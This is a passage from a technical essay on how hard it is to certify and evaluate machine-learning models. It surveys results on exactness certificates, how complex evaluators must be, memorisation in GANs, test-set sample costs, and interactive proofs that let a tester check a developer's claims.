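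Certification is hard when a class contains functions that differ on very few inputs, whatever the size of the class. György and colleagues prove a general version of this for random examples. If the two most similar functions in a class disagree on a share p of inputs, any learner given fewer than 1/(2p) examples has at least a one in four chance of picking the wrong function for at least one choice of the correct function. For parity functions p is 1/2, but for "at least as large" and "strictly larger" on 32-bit numbers p is one in 4.3 billion.

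Training might also avoid the faulty functions that a large network could represent. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave this question open, and Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) offer some encouraging evidence in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. They trained small networks to do arithmetic on a grid by reading one cell at a time, writing a symbol and moving to another cell. For binary addition, the training examples showed every step of the schoolbook method on numbers of up to three digits.

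A faulty procedure can match the schoolbook method on every such sum and still stop too early on longer ones. Papazov and colleagues constructed one with 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct procedure. They then trained networks with room for 22 or 33 states, enough to learn either procedure. In five of the six configurations, the network passed every test with numbers of up to 5,000 digits. Multiplication also has a similar faulty procedure, but the same proportion succeeded at it with numbers of up to 1,000 digits.

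György and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained a transformer to solve simple logic problems step by step. It was right on almost all problems like those in training and on 99.9% of problems from a different generator, but it still didn't solve every problem correctly. They also cite a transformer whose initial weights solved a logic problem exactly, until further training on examples of that problem destroyed the exact solution. In the binary-addition experiment, 44 of the 150 models at 12 bits passed both checks but still had errors.

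Even when training favours general rules, a tester can't always know how long the test inputs have to be. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two grid procedures and calculate a length such that, if the procedures agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The researchers therefore extracted explicit procedures from their trained networks and proved those correct for inputs of every length. Extending the proofs to the networks themselves requires additional assumptions, which their experiments support.

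Engineers who test electronic devices and communication protocols have long had to make assumptions of this kind. They often model a system as a *finite state machine*, which moves between a limited number of internal states. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager (2024) explains that test suites can catch every fault in a system if it has no more than a given number of states beyond those in its specification. These suites grow exponentially with the number of extra states, so engineers can run them only when that number is small. Vaandrager instead proposes assuming that a known set of input sequences, each followed by a few arbitrary inputs, reaches every state of the system. Testers of neural networks would need a comparable assumption about which errors training can leave behind, and nobody has established one for large models.

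### Ways around the limit

The results on certificates assume that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that a trusted verifier could supply counterexamples, or that a model's intermediate steps could show where to look for errors. But finding counterexamples is the original problem, unless the verifier can do more than query the model. For some tasks, a model can attach a checkable proof to each answer, so users don't need a certificate for the whole model.

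Formal verification uses a network's internal structure to prove a statement about all its inputs. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) applied it to 15 small networks whose weights a language model had written from plain-language descriptions, without any training. They proved that 12 were exact on every input in a stated range, after correcting one constant in one network. Each proof took about a minute or less.

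One of these networks checks whether a 16-digit card number is valid. There are 10¹⁶ possible numbers, but many of them put the network into the same internal state, so the proof had to cover only 145 states and took a tenth of a second. For a network that finds shortest paths, the analysis also showed that it stops being exact at distances above 4,096.

The largest of these networks has fewer than 200,000 weights, and they are all unusually easy to verify because most of their weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. Trained networks rarely have such simple weights, so the speed of these proofs is weak evidence of how long it would take to verify a large language model.

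A developer can also design a system so that a short test covers everything it can do. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) adapted a language model with about 870 million parameters to do arithmetic on a digital sheet of paper. At each step the model sees only the current operation and three cells of the sheet. It outputs a digit, any carry or borrow, and the next operation. Ordinary software then writes the result and moves to the next cells. Only 2,446 combinations of operation and cells can arise, however long the numbers are, so a model that handles all of them correctly makes no errors in any calculation.

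The adapted model passed all 2,446 checks in three and a half minutes on a laptop. It was far easier to certify than the transformers in the binary-addition experiment, even though it has more than 4,000 times as many parameters. Mohsenvand had trained it on the same 2,446 cases. That would invalidate an ordinary benchmark, but it did no harm here because there were no other cases on which the model could fail.

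The restriction on what the model sees is essential. Mohsenvand proves that if each step can also read the earlier steps, as when a language model writes out its reasoning, then for any finite set of tests there is a model that passes them all but fails on a longer calculation. In a comparison on 220 long sums and products, the adapted model answered every problem correctly, while GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of ten other language models, answered 217 correctly. Its three wrong answers, to sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, had the same form as its correct ones.

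The certificate doesn't cover the ordinary software or the translation of a question into a calculation. A conversational version of the model wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems. György and colleagues acknowledge that exactness is especially hard to verify in natural language, where people can express the same statement in many ways. They also do not expect a model to be correct on all new inputs in tasks such as image recognition, where only examples define the right answer.

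## How complex must the evaluator be compared with the model?

Murty and colleagues' principle P2 requires more complex evaluators as well as more test examples. Theoretical results support this for some claims. If evaluators must judge each response unaided, a model moderately larger than they are can satisfy all of them without having the capability being tested. But a simple evaluator can test a far more complex model if it has an answer key or can ask follow-up questions.

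### What it means to pass a test

Whether a coin toss is random enough depends on who is calling it. To make this precise, cryptographers define a *distinguisher* as any procedure that receives an outcome and accepts or rejects it. A source P is ε-pseudorandom against a class of distinguishers if every distinguisher d in the class satisfies

$$\big|\Pr_{x\sim P}[d\text{ accepts }x]-\Pr_{x\sim U}[d\text{ accepts }x]\big|<\varepsilon,$$

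where U is a truly random source. The left-hand side is the distinguisher's *advantage*. The distinction in the definition of pseudointelligence is the same quantity, with a model in place of P and the real capability in place of U.

Suppose a machine alternates strictly between heads and tails. A distinguisher that sees one toss at a random moment gets heads half the time, as it would with a fair coin, so its advantage is zero. Another distinguisher sees two tosses in a row and accepts if they match. It never accepts the machine but accepts a fair coin half the time, so its advantage is 0.5. The machine is perfectly pseudorandom against distinguishers that see only one toss, even though anyone who sees a few tosses in a row can predict the next one.

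*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a small advantage can therefore mean either that the two sources are close or that the distinguishers are too weak to detect the difference.

### How a modest model can satisfy every evaluator

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009) that for any class of distinguishers and any target, however complex, there is a *simulator* that none of the distinguishers can tell from the target with an advantage above ε. The simulator is only moderately more complex than the distinguishers. So when distinguishers fail to tell a model from its target, the reason may always be that the distinguishers are too weak.

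*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to models that predict probabilities, such as a cancer patient's chance of surviving for five years. Each evaluator receives a patient's record and an outcome, which is either what really happened or a random draw using the model's predicted probability. The model passes if no evaluator in the class accepts one kind of outcome noticeably more often than the other.

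To see why a modest model can pass, let g(x) be the true chance of survival for a patient with record x, and h(x) the model's prediction. The construction starts with h = 0 for everyone. If some evaluator still has an advantage above ε, let f(x) be its verdict on the record with "survived" minus its verdict on the same record with "died", counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. The average of f(x)(g(x) − h(x)) is then above ε or, if f has the wrong sign, below −ε, in which case −f takes its place. So f shows in which direction to correct the predictions. Replacing h by h + εf changes the mean squared error by

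$$\mathbb E\big[(g-h)^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(g-h-\varepsilon f)^2\big]=2\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\big[f\,(g-h)\big]-\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E\big[f^2\big]>2\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^2.$$

The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/ε² corrections, or 100 when ε = 0.1. A slightly longer argument keeps the predictions between 0 and 1.

Every correction adds one evaluator's calculation to the model. If the evaluators are circuits of size s, the finished model has size on the order of s/ε². This size doesn't depend on how complex the real process is, because the model has to match only what the evaluators can detect.

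Such a model can be badly wrong. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no evaluator in the class can distinguish the two groups from their records. A model that predicts a 50% chance of survival for everyone then passes, although its predictions don't distinguish the groups either. Dwork and colleagues conclude that developers could train an incorrect model without any efficient inspection detecting the error.

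This supports P2. Once models are moderately larger than a fixed class of such evaluators, a pass shows only that the model matches reality in the ways the evaluators can check.

### Why a larger evaluator is no guarantee

Testers could respond by making evaluators larger than the models, which works for some tasks. Trevisan and colleagues show that for every size s there is a yes-or-no task on which no circuit of size s gets much more than half the answers right, but a moderately larger circuit gets them all right. An evaluator of that larger size can work out each answer itself and compare it with the model's, so it can easily detect that any model of size s does poorly on the task.

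But a larger evaluator doesn't help with every task. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that every yes-or-no task has a *supersimulator*, which satisfies evaluators far larger than itself. For any power k, there is a simulator of some size s that satisfies every evaluator of size up to s^k. If k = 2 and s is a million gates, the simulator satisfies evaluators with up to a trillion gates.

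One way to prove this is to repeat the corrections above while letting the evaluators grow with the model. When the model has size s, evaluators of size s^k may test it. If one of them finds a difference, the correction adds that evaluator to the model, which makes the model much larger. Each correction still lowers the mean squared error by at least ε², so with ε = 0.1 there can be at most a hundred corrections. The model must therefore eventually reach a size s at which no evaluator of size s^k finds a difference.

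The two results are compatible because Trevisan and colleagues fix the model's size and then find a task that is too hard for it, whereas Dwork and Tankala fix the task and then find a size that works. That size may be far too large to build. For inputs of n bits, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed upper limit is around n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰. Dwork and Tankala's theorem therefore disproves the general rule that an evaluator is adequate if it exceeds the model by some fixed power, but it doesn't show that supersimulators of practical size exist.

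Comparing sizes can also mislead because equally large classes of evaluators can differ in how hard they are to satisfy. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) gives an example in which the inputs are split into two halves. Every model gives the same correct prediction throughout the first half but may predict anything in the second. One class of evaluators examines only the first half, and an equally large class examines only the second. Every model satisfies the first class, but satisfying the second takes accurate predictions on the second half. Comparing log|E| with log|G|, the measure of expressivity that Murty and colleagues call naive, would miss this difference.

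### Memorised examples that pass for the real thing

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains a model, called the generator, against an evaluator, called the discriminator. The generator produces items such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real pictures. The generator improves by learning from the fakes that the discriminator detects. Training ends when the discriminator can do little better than guess.

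Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, ask what the generator has learned at that point. They prove that it may have learned nothing beyond a list of examples. If a discriminator has p parameters, a generator that memorises on the order of

$$\frac{p\,\ln(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

real pictures and shows them at random can keep the discriminator's advantage below ε. This leaves out constants and terms that describe how smoothly the discriminator's output changes with its parameters.

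The proof relies on discriminators with p parameters differing in only a limited number of ways. Each discriminator accepts pictures from a large random sample of real pictures about as often as it accepts real pictures in general. With enough pictures in the sample, this holds for all the discriminators at once. Giving the discriminator more real pictures to learn from doesn't help, because the obstacle is its limited capacity.

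There are at most 2^16,000 discriminators with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each. By the union bound, about 555,000 memorised pictures are enough to keep the advantage of every one of them below 0.1, with 95% confidence. Detecting a generator that has memorised ten times as many pictures could take a discriminator with ten times as many parameters. If developers use more training data each year, discriminators would have to grow in proportion to the data to rule out memorisation in this way.

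But the theorem covers only discriminators that are given one picture at a time. An evaluator that gets many pictures together can look for repeats. About 1,800 random draws from 555,000 memorised pictures have a 95% chance of including the same picture twice, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. Real pictures from a vast collection would almost never repeat. This evaluator needs no learned parameters, although it would have to recognise near-duplicates if the generator slightly altered each picture.

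Memorisation is also less useful to a model that has to answer questions. A GAN can output any picture it has memorised, but a language model has to respond to whatever the tester asks. The tester can write new questions, so memorised answers don't help unless the questions have leaked. The theorem is therefore more relevant to claims about open-ended output, such as the claim that a model can write a wide variety of stories.

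### What a richer class of evaluators costs

The union bound also gives the price of choosing among evaluators. Suppose a tester has a finite class E of evaluators and wants to find one that can tell the model from a real expert. The tester has to know how often each evaluator accepts the expert's responses. To estimate all these acceptance rates to within ε, with failure probability δ, it is enough to have

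$$n=\frac{\ln(2|E|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

examples. For a single evaluator, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185. A class whose members take 1,000 bits to describe needs about 34,800, and one whose members take 2,000 bits needs about 69,500. For large classes, doubling the length of the description nearly doubles the number of examples. The tester also has to run the model to estimate how often each evaluator accepts its responses, but this takes no further examples from the expert.

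The formula contains the size of the evaluator class but not the size of the model class. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, find the same for GANs. Their guarantee depends on the set of discriminators but not on the generator's size. They explain that this set has to be rich enough to identify the true distribution, but small enough that its results on a sample hold more generally. They also prove that even single-neuron networks are, as a class, rich enough to detect any difference between two distributions. But the difference may be too small to measure with a realistic number of examples, so a richer class of evaluators can still be useful.

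If evaluators needed as many parameters as the models they evaluate, the test set would have to grow in proportion to parameter count. When developers split additional compute evenly between model size and data, parameter count grows as the square root of compute, so the test set would grow about 2.2-fold a year at the current rate. It would already be impractically large. For evaluators with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, the size of Chinchilla, the formula gives about 39 trillion examples even at a tolerance of ten percentage points, while Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

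The tester can often do much better than this. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026), the tester knows a reference distribution and has to decide whether samples come from it or from a distribution that some evaluator in a class could tell apart from it. Checking whether 100-bit strings are uniformly random would take on the order of 10¹⁵ samples if the tester wanted to detect every possible difference. If it only has to detect differences that evaluators in a class with VC dimension d could detect, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough.

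Even d/ε² can overestimate the number of examples needed, because the tester only needs to learn whether some evaluator detects a difference, not which one. Suppose each evaluator accepts the numbers that fall in any of k chosen intervals. Learning a good set of intervals takes a number of examples proportional to k, but testing whether any such evaluator would detect a difference can take a number proportional only to √k.

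Bun and colleagues also bound the number of samples needed for classes in general, using *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the best evaluator in a class can match random labels on m samples. If this value is small compared with ε, about m samples are enough. If it is above 4ε, the tester needs at least on the order of √m samples. The exact requirement between these limits is an open problem, and the bounds don't provide a fast way to search the class.

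Richer evaluators also raise the cost of building the model. Hu and colleagues recount an earlier result that a developer can build an outcome-indistinguishable model from a number of examples on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}\ln\frac{|E|}{\varepsilon\delta}.$$

They replace the logarithm with a finer measure of the evaluator class, related to VC dimension, and prove a matching lower bound. For a claim of this kind, the number of examples needed grows with the richness of the evaluator class, for both training and testing. This partly answers the question Murty and colleagues left open about how m and n are related, but only for developers whose sole goal is to satisfy a given class of evaluators.

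### When a simple evaluator is enough

The calculation for Chinchilla-sized evaluators assumes that the tester uses the examples to choose all of the evaluator's parameters, which testers rarely do. If they choose an existing language model as the judge before collecting the examples, |E| is 1 however many parameters the model has. Choosing among 1,000 instructions to that judge takes 530 examples at the same tolerance and confidence. An evaluator can therefore use a lot of computation without needing many test examples.

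The evaluator often needs little computation. If each question has one right answer and the tester has the key, the evaluator only has to compare the model's answer string with the one in the key. That is enough to certify average accuracy for a model of any size.

This doesn't contradict the simulator theorem, because the answer key contains information that the theorem's evaluators lack. Those evaluators see either the real outcome or the model's, never both for the same patient. In the example with two hidden groups, a tester who knows what happened to each patient can ask the model to predict individual outcomes. A perfect predictor always matches the records, while a model that guesses at random matches them only half the time.

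An answer key is less useful when there is no single right answer. If survival were a coin toss for every patient, even the best possible predictor would match only about half the recorded outcomes. Similarly, an expert's summary of a text will almost never match the stored summary word for word. An evaluator that demands an exact match would reject the expert and the model alike, so it would barely distinguish between them.

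Follow-up questions can also make up for an evaluator's lack of computing power. Dwork and colleagues compare evaluators that see only a model's predictions for sampled patients with evaluators that may also ask about other patients. For evaluators that can't ask questions, a model with a size on the order of s/ε² is enough to pass. For evaluators that can ask q questions, the proven size rises to

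$$s\cdot q^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

This is only an upper limit, but Dwork and colleagues also show that some tasks require models far more complex than their evaluators. One is counting the groups of k people in a network who all know one another, which, as far as anyone knows, becomes much harder as k increases. But an evaluator can check a count for groups of four by asking the model, for each person, how many groups of three there are among that person's acquaintances. The sum of the answers should be four times the model's count, because each group of four is counted once for every member.

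The model could give wrong answers that are consistent with one another, so the chain of checks has to start with a problem the evaluator can solve unaided. Each later step relies on answers that earlier checks have covered. The evaluator also has to convert each question into several random-looking ones, because a model that is right on average may still be wrong about a particular network. For a network of v people, such evaluators ask roughly v questions and take time that grows roughly as v³, whatever the value of k. Under standard assumptions about the difficulty of counting groups, the time a passing model needs grows as v raised to a power proportional to k. The tolerance has to shrink as k grows.

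Dwork and colleagues argue on these grounds that auditors of risk-prediction software should be able to query it rather than receive only its past predictions. Testers of language models can usually ask as many questions as their budget allows. It is harder to find tasks where answers to easy questions help check answers to hard ones. Counting is one such task, but for writing a persuasive essay there are no obvious easier questions that would help in this way.

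The evaluator class may also stay fixed because the claim is about how outputs seem to a particular audience. Arora and colleagues suggest that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, a GAN could produce pictures that look real to people without learning the true distribution. Such pictures would be good enough for a film studio, whose audience doesn't become more discerning when developers train larger models. A hospital that wants its letters to be clear to patients also has a fixed class of evaluators.

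The hospital would need much stronger evaluators to support a claim that nobody can distinguish the model's medical advice from a leading specialist's. These would include other specialists with plenty of time and, increasingly, other AI systems. If the claim is meant to hold against the best evaluators available, the class of evaluators has to expand as the best ones improve. P2's requirement for more complex evaluators is most convincing for claims of this kind.

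### Static, adversarial and model-based tests

People test language models with three main kinds of evaluator, which differ in what they search for and in what takes more effort as models improve.

| Test | What the tester searches for | Main cost as models improve | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, with an answer key | Nothing | More questions, if the required error rate falls | Average accuracy |
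| Adversarial | Questions that a second model gets wrong | More candidate questions for each failure found | Finding weaknesses |
| Model-based | Useful questions, or a reliable judge | Examples for choosing and checking the judge | Open-ended responses |

A static test gives the clearest guarantee because the tester makes no choices after seeing the examples. But it easily misses errors that are rare among its questions, such as mistakes on sums with unusually long runs of carries.

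Adversarial tests look for questions that expose such errors. Murty and colleagues identify the main resources as the number of initial questions and the complexity of the second model that filters them. If that model fails on 2% of questions, a tester needs about 15,000 candidates to collect 300 that it gets wrong. If the tester uses a better model that fails on 0.2%, the number rises to 150,000. Testers can reduce this number by rewriting a question until the model fails, but this takes more work per question.

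Questions chosen this way can't establish an error rate on ordinary queries, and they are most useful if the model under test shares the second model's weaknesses. An error confirmed by an answer key is real however many questions the tester searched to find it, so no union bound is needed. The statistical penalty for a rich evaluator class matters only when the search finds nothing and the tester wants to conclude that no evaluator in the class would have found an error.

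Murty and colleagues describe two ways to write the questions with models. In one, people write templates and a language model fills them in. In the other, one model generates questions and a second picks out those that target the capability. Both methods can produce many questions with little effort, but the results apply to the distribution of questions the models generate, which may differ from the distribution the claim is about.

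Using a model as the judge carries a further risk, which is clearest when the judge is a copy of the model under test. Suppose the copy accepts an answer only if it would have given the same answer itself, and the model is right on 80% of questions. The judge then accepts all of the model's answers but only 80% of a perfect respondent's. This difference of 20 percentage points is evidence of the model's errors, but a tester who sees only the model's score of 100% will miss it. To find it, the tester has to give the same judge answers known to be correct and treat their lower acceptance rate as a warning.

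## Can checking a model take fewer examples than training it?

Suppose a company trains a model to detect a disease from blood samples and tells a hospital that the model's error rate is 5%. By Hoeffding's bound, the hospital can check this to within two percentage points with 4,612 fresh examples, however the company built the model. If the company also claims that no other model in the same class would do much better, the hospital needs evidence about every model in that class to check the claim, and the number of examples it needs usually grows with the richness of the class.

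Write L(h) for the error rate of the company's model h, and L(H) for the lowest error rate of any model in the class H. The claim that h is *near-best* is then

$$L(h)\le L(H)+\varepsilon.$$

The hospital can estimate L(h) from few labelled examples, but L(H) is much harder to estimate. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020) that a model with 15% error could be remarkably good for its class or very poor. The obvious way to find out is to search the class for a better model, which takes on the order of d/ε² labelled examples if the class has VC dimension d.

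Safety testers make a claim of the same form when they conclude that no fine-tuned version of a model can carry out a dangerous task. The class is then all the fine-tuned versions, and the testers need to show that even the best of them does badly at the task.

The difficulty disappears if everyone knows that some model in the class makes no errors, though few real tasks come with this guarantee. L(H) is then zero, so the hospital only has to measure L(h), which takes the same number of examples for every class. Finding a good model still takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, so the ratio of training examples to checking examples grows without limit as d increases.

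### Checking a score with the developer's help

Grading answers often takes more work than collecting questions. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how a tester can leave most of the grading to an untrusted developer. The tester draws the questions after training ends. The developer runs the model on them, grades every answer and returns the grades, and the tester regrades a few answers chosen at random.

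With 4,612 questions, the average of honest grades is again within two points of the true accuracy. To shift that average by more than another two points, the developer would have to falsify more than 2% of the grades. A random check of 149 answers would then have at least a 95% chance of exposing a false grade. The tester grades 149 answers instead of 4,612, but the margin of error is wider.

More generally, let g be the gap between the largest error in a claimed score that the tester must accept and the smallest that the tester must catch. The number of questions grows as 1/g², but the number of answers the tester has to grade grows only as 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that the tester can't grade fewer answers than this, and can't use fewer questions either unless the true score is close to 0% or 100%.

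Graders can also disagree in good faith. If the two sides would give opposite verdicts on 1% of answers, the method works only for gaps above two percentage points.

### Proving that no cutoff does better

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *verification* to check claims that a model is near-best. A tester with few examples exchanges messages with a developer who has more data and computing power but may be dishonest. If the developer follows the protocol, the tester must end up with a near-best model with probability at least 1 − δ. If the developer cheats, the probability that the tester accepts a model that isn't near-best must be at most δ, even if the developer has unlimited computing power.

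The simplest example uses rules that classify a patient as ill if the level of some substance in the blood is at or above a cutoff. Suppose the company offers a cutoff of 50. It also claims that 6% of all patients are ill and have a level below 40, and that another 6% are healthy and have a level of 60 or more.

If both claims are true, every possible cutoff has an error rate of at least 6%, because a cutoff of 40 or higher misses all the ill patients below 40, and a lower cutoff wrongly flags all the healthy patients at 60 or above. The hospital therefore has to estimate only three numbers: the share of patients in each of these two groups and the error rate of the cutoff on offer. By Hoeffding's bound and the union bound, 5,985 patients are enough to estimate all three to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

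Goldwasser and colleagues call the pair of numbers a *certificate of loss*. It proves that every model in a class has at least a certain error rate, whereas the certificates for exact correctness single out one function. This lower bound isn't tight. Suppose 50 is the best cutoff, and it misclassifies both groups and nobody else, for an error rate of 12%. The certificate still proves only that every cutoff has an error rate of at least 6%, because a cutoff has to misclassify one of the groups but not necessarily both. The protocol can therefore show only that L(h) is at most about twice L(H).

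### Checking thousands of cutoffs at once

For a single cutoff, the hospital could find the best value itself with about as many examples as it would need to check the company's. Checking takes fewer examples than training when the model has many separate parts. Suppose the company divides patients into d groups and chooses a cutoff for each. The class of such models has VC dimension d. The company sends a cutoff and a certificate for every group, and the hospital tests whether the whole list of claimed shares matches its patients, without estimating each share separately.

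Suppose we want to check a simpler claim, that 10,000 groups of patients are all equally common. Estimating the size of every group would take many times 10,000 patients. Checking the claim takes fewer because we can just count pairs of patients from the same group, which are more likely if some groups are much more common than others. Among n patients there are about n²/2 pairs, so pairs from the same group start to appear when n is around √10,000 = 100. A moderate multiple of 100 patients is enough to notice an excess of them.

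Goldwasser and colleagues show that with a test of this kind, the number of examples the hospital needs grows only about as √d. They also prove that without the company's help, any method that can tell whether the best error rate in this class is low or high needs at least on the order of d/log d examples.

The hospital can use fewer examples because the company gives it a very accurate list. To make that list, an honest company may need on the order of d³ examples, far more than it would need just to find good cutoffs. The number of examples the hospital needs also grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the tolerance. At a tolerance of ten percentage points, checking takes fewer examples than learning only when d exceeds about 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

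Later protocols are much more practical. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026; first appeared in 2023) considers rules that answer yes within any of d chosen intervals. The company divides the number line into short stretches that are each equally likely to contain an example. There are on the order of d/ε stretches, and the company reports how often each label occurs in each one. The hospital tests the whole list of frequencies at once. If the list passes, the hospital can work out a near-best set of intervals from it without more examples.

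This takes the hospital on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples, and the result is near-best without the factor of two. Bun and colleagues lower the number of examples to the order of √d/ε². They also give a protocol for collections of k separate rectangles, or boxes in more dimensions, but its number of examples grows roughly as k^(6/7). For k = 10,000, k^(6/7) is about 2,700, while √k is 100.

### Why the saving stops at a square root

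No protocol of this kind can do better than a square root. Mutreja and Shafer prove that for every class with VC dimension d, a tester who can be wrong at most a third of the time needs at least

$$n\ge\frac{C\sqrt d-c}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled examples, where C and c are fixed positive constants. This holds even if the developer knows the true distribution perfectly.

The proof takes d equally common inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and compares two situations. In the first, every label is a fair coin toss, so every model has an error rate of ½. In the second, each input has its own slightly biased coin, which gives one of the two labels with probability ½ + ε, so the best model has an error rate of ½ − ε. A dishonest developer in the second situation could pretend that the coins are fair and offer a useless model, so the tester must be able to tell the two situations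 apart.

If the tester doesn't know which way each coin is biased, a single label from an input looks like a fair toss. The tester can detect the bias only from repeated inputs, because two labels from the same biased coin agree with probability ½ + 2ε² instead of ½. Detecting a difference this small takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ repeated pairs. There are about n²/(2d) such pairs among n examples, so n must be on the order of √d/ε².

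For some classes of rules, checking can't achieve even the square-root saving. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with about d² possible inputs, in which every rule labels exactly half of the inputs "yes". Suppose the right answer is always yes. Each rule is then wrong on the inputs it labels "no", so the best rule is the one whose "no" inputs come up least often. To check that a rule is near-best, the tester has to know a good deal about which inputs are common. With d² inputs, this takes on the order of √(d²) = d examples, as many as learning takes apart from a logarithmic factor. The result applies when the tester must end up with a rule from the class.

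The table compares these requirements for d = 10,000 and a tolerance of ten percentage points. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the figures are useful only for comparison with one another.

| Task | Growth | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measure one model's error rate | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Find a near-best model without help | d/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Verify d cutoffs, to within a factor of two | √d/ε⁶ | 100,000,000 |
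| Verify d intervals, earlier protocol | √d/ε^2.5 | 32,000 |
| Verify d intervals, improved protocol | √d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Lower limit for verifying any class | √d/ε² | 10,000 |

If the VC dimension d rises in proportion to the number of parameters, and developers split extra compute evenly between parameters and data, √d grows as the fourth root of training compute. At the current rate of compute growth, √d rises about 1.5-fold a year, or 7.5-fold over five years. But the protocols above are for cutoffs, intervals and boxes, and nobody has an efficient one for the class of all large neural networks.

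### Letting the developer supply the labels

The lower limit on labelled examples applies when the same input can have different labels at different times. If each input has one fixed label, a tester can use far fewer. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a protocol for every finite class, and the number of labelled examples it needs doesn't depend on d.

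The tester collects a large number of unlabelled inputs, mixes in a few whose labels the tester already knows, and sends them all to the developer in random order. The developer labels everything and returns the model that fits best. The tester rejects if the developer gets any of the known labels wrong. Because the developer can't tell which labels the tester knows, a developer who mislabels more than a small share of the inputs will almost certainly be rejected. At a tolerance of ten points and a 5% failure probability, the protocol uses 296 labelled inputs.

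The tester must also check that the model is close to the best fit for these labels. To do this, Gur and colleagues use an existing method for checking a long computation without repeating it. The developer has to carry out that computation in full, which means trying every model in the class, and this is impossible for networks of realistic size. The tester also needs on the order of d/ε² unlabelled inputs, or a million in the example with d = 10,000.

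The developer's work can be manageable for more structured classes, such as rules that depend on only k of n features. For example, a disease risk might depend on three genes out of 20,000. A developer who doesn't know which features matter needs more examples as n grows, but the number of examples the tester needs depends only on k and the tolerance.

A tester may also be able to use two competing developers to check each other. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a researcher who wants to choose the better of two models that predict how proteins interact, when each true answer requires an expensive experiment. The researcher sends a random sample of proteins to two competing companies, and both report the models' predictions and the true answers. If the reports differ, the researcher settles one of the differences with a single experiment and relies on the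 company that was right.

One experiment is enough if at least one company is honest. If both give the same false answers, the researcher has no disagreement to investigate. The honest company must obtain all the true answers, so the protocol moves most of the work from the researcher to that company. Canetti and colleagues extend the method to pairs of models that both have tiny error rates, where a random sample would rarely include an error. The researcher still needs only one query, but the companies' work generally grows exponentially with the length of the inputs.

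### Estimating the best possible score without help

*Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) showed that a tester can sometimes estimate how well the best linear model would do without finding that model or getting help from a developer. A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each of d features by a coefficient and adding the results.

Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and that the features and labels all have mean 0 and variance 1. Write x for the list of features of an example and y for its label. The best coefficients are then β = E[yx], and the share of the variation in y that the best model explains is the sum of their squares, |β|². For two independent examples (x, y) and (x′, y′),

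$$\mathbb E\big[\,y\,y'\,(x\cdot x')\,\big]=\beta\cdot\beta=|\beta|^2.$$

A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, with a variance of around d. But n examples contain about n²/2 pairs, and averaging over all of them reduces the typical error to the order of √d/n. With d = 10,000, about 1,000 examples give an error of around 0.1, ignoring constants. Those 1,000 examples leave each of the 10,000 coefficients almost unknown, and approximating them all well takes at least on the order of 10,000 examples.

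A tester could use this to judge whether a simple probe of a model's internal activity has any chance of working before collecting enough data to train it. The calculation relies on knowing how the features are correlated, which a tester can often estimate from unlabelled inputs. Without that knowledge, Kong and Valiant's method still needs fewer than d examples, but the advantage shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller.

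### Certificates that any user can check

Interactive protocols require the developer to answer every tester separately. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes certificates that a developer publishes once and any user can check later. The certificates apply to training methods that learn about the data only through averages, such as the share of patients over 60 who have a disease. Many common methods, including gradient descent, work this way.

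A developer who chooses each of k averages in light of earlier results needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √k, as with a reused test set. But once training has ended, the list of questions is fixed. The developer publishes the questions and answers, and by the union bound a user can check all of them on one fresh sample. For a tolerance of two percentage points and 95% confidence, 16,125 examples are enough to check 10,000 averages, and 21,881 are enough to check a million.

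The user also reruns the training method with the published answers to confirm that it produces those questions and that model. If everything matches, the model is as good for the user's data as one that the same method could have produced from that data directly. This guarantee holds even if the developer trained on a different population, so a hospital can check a certificate against its own patients. The model is guaranteed to be near-best only if the training method reliably finds near-best models.

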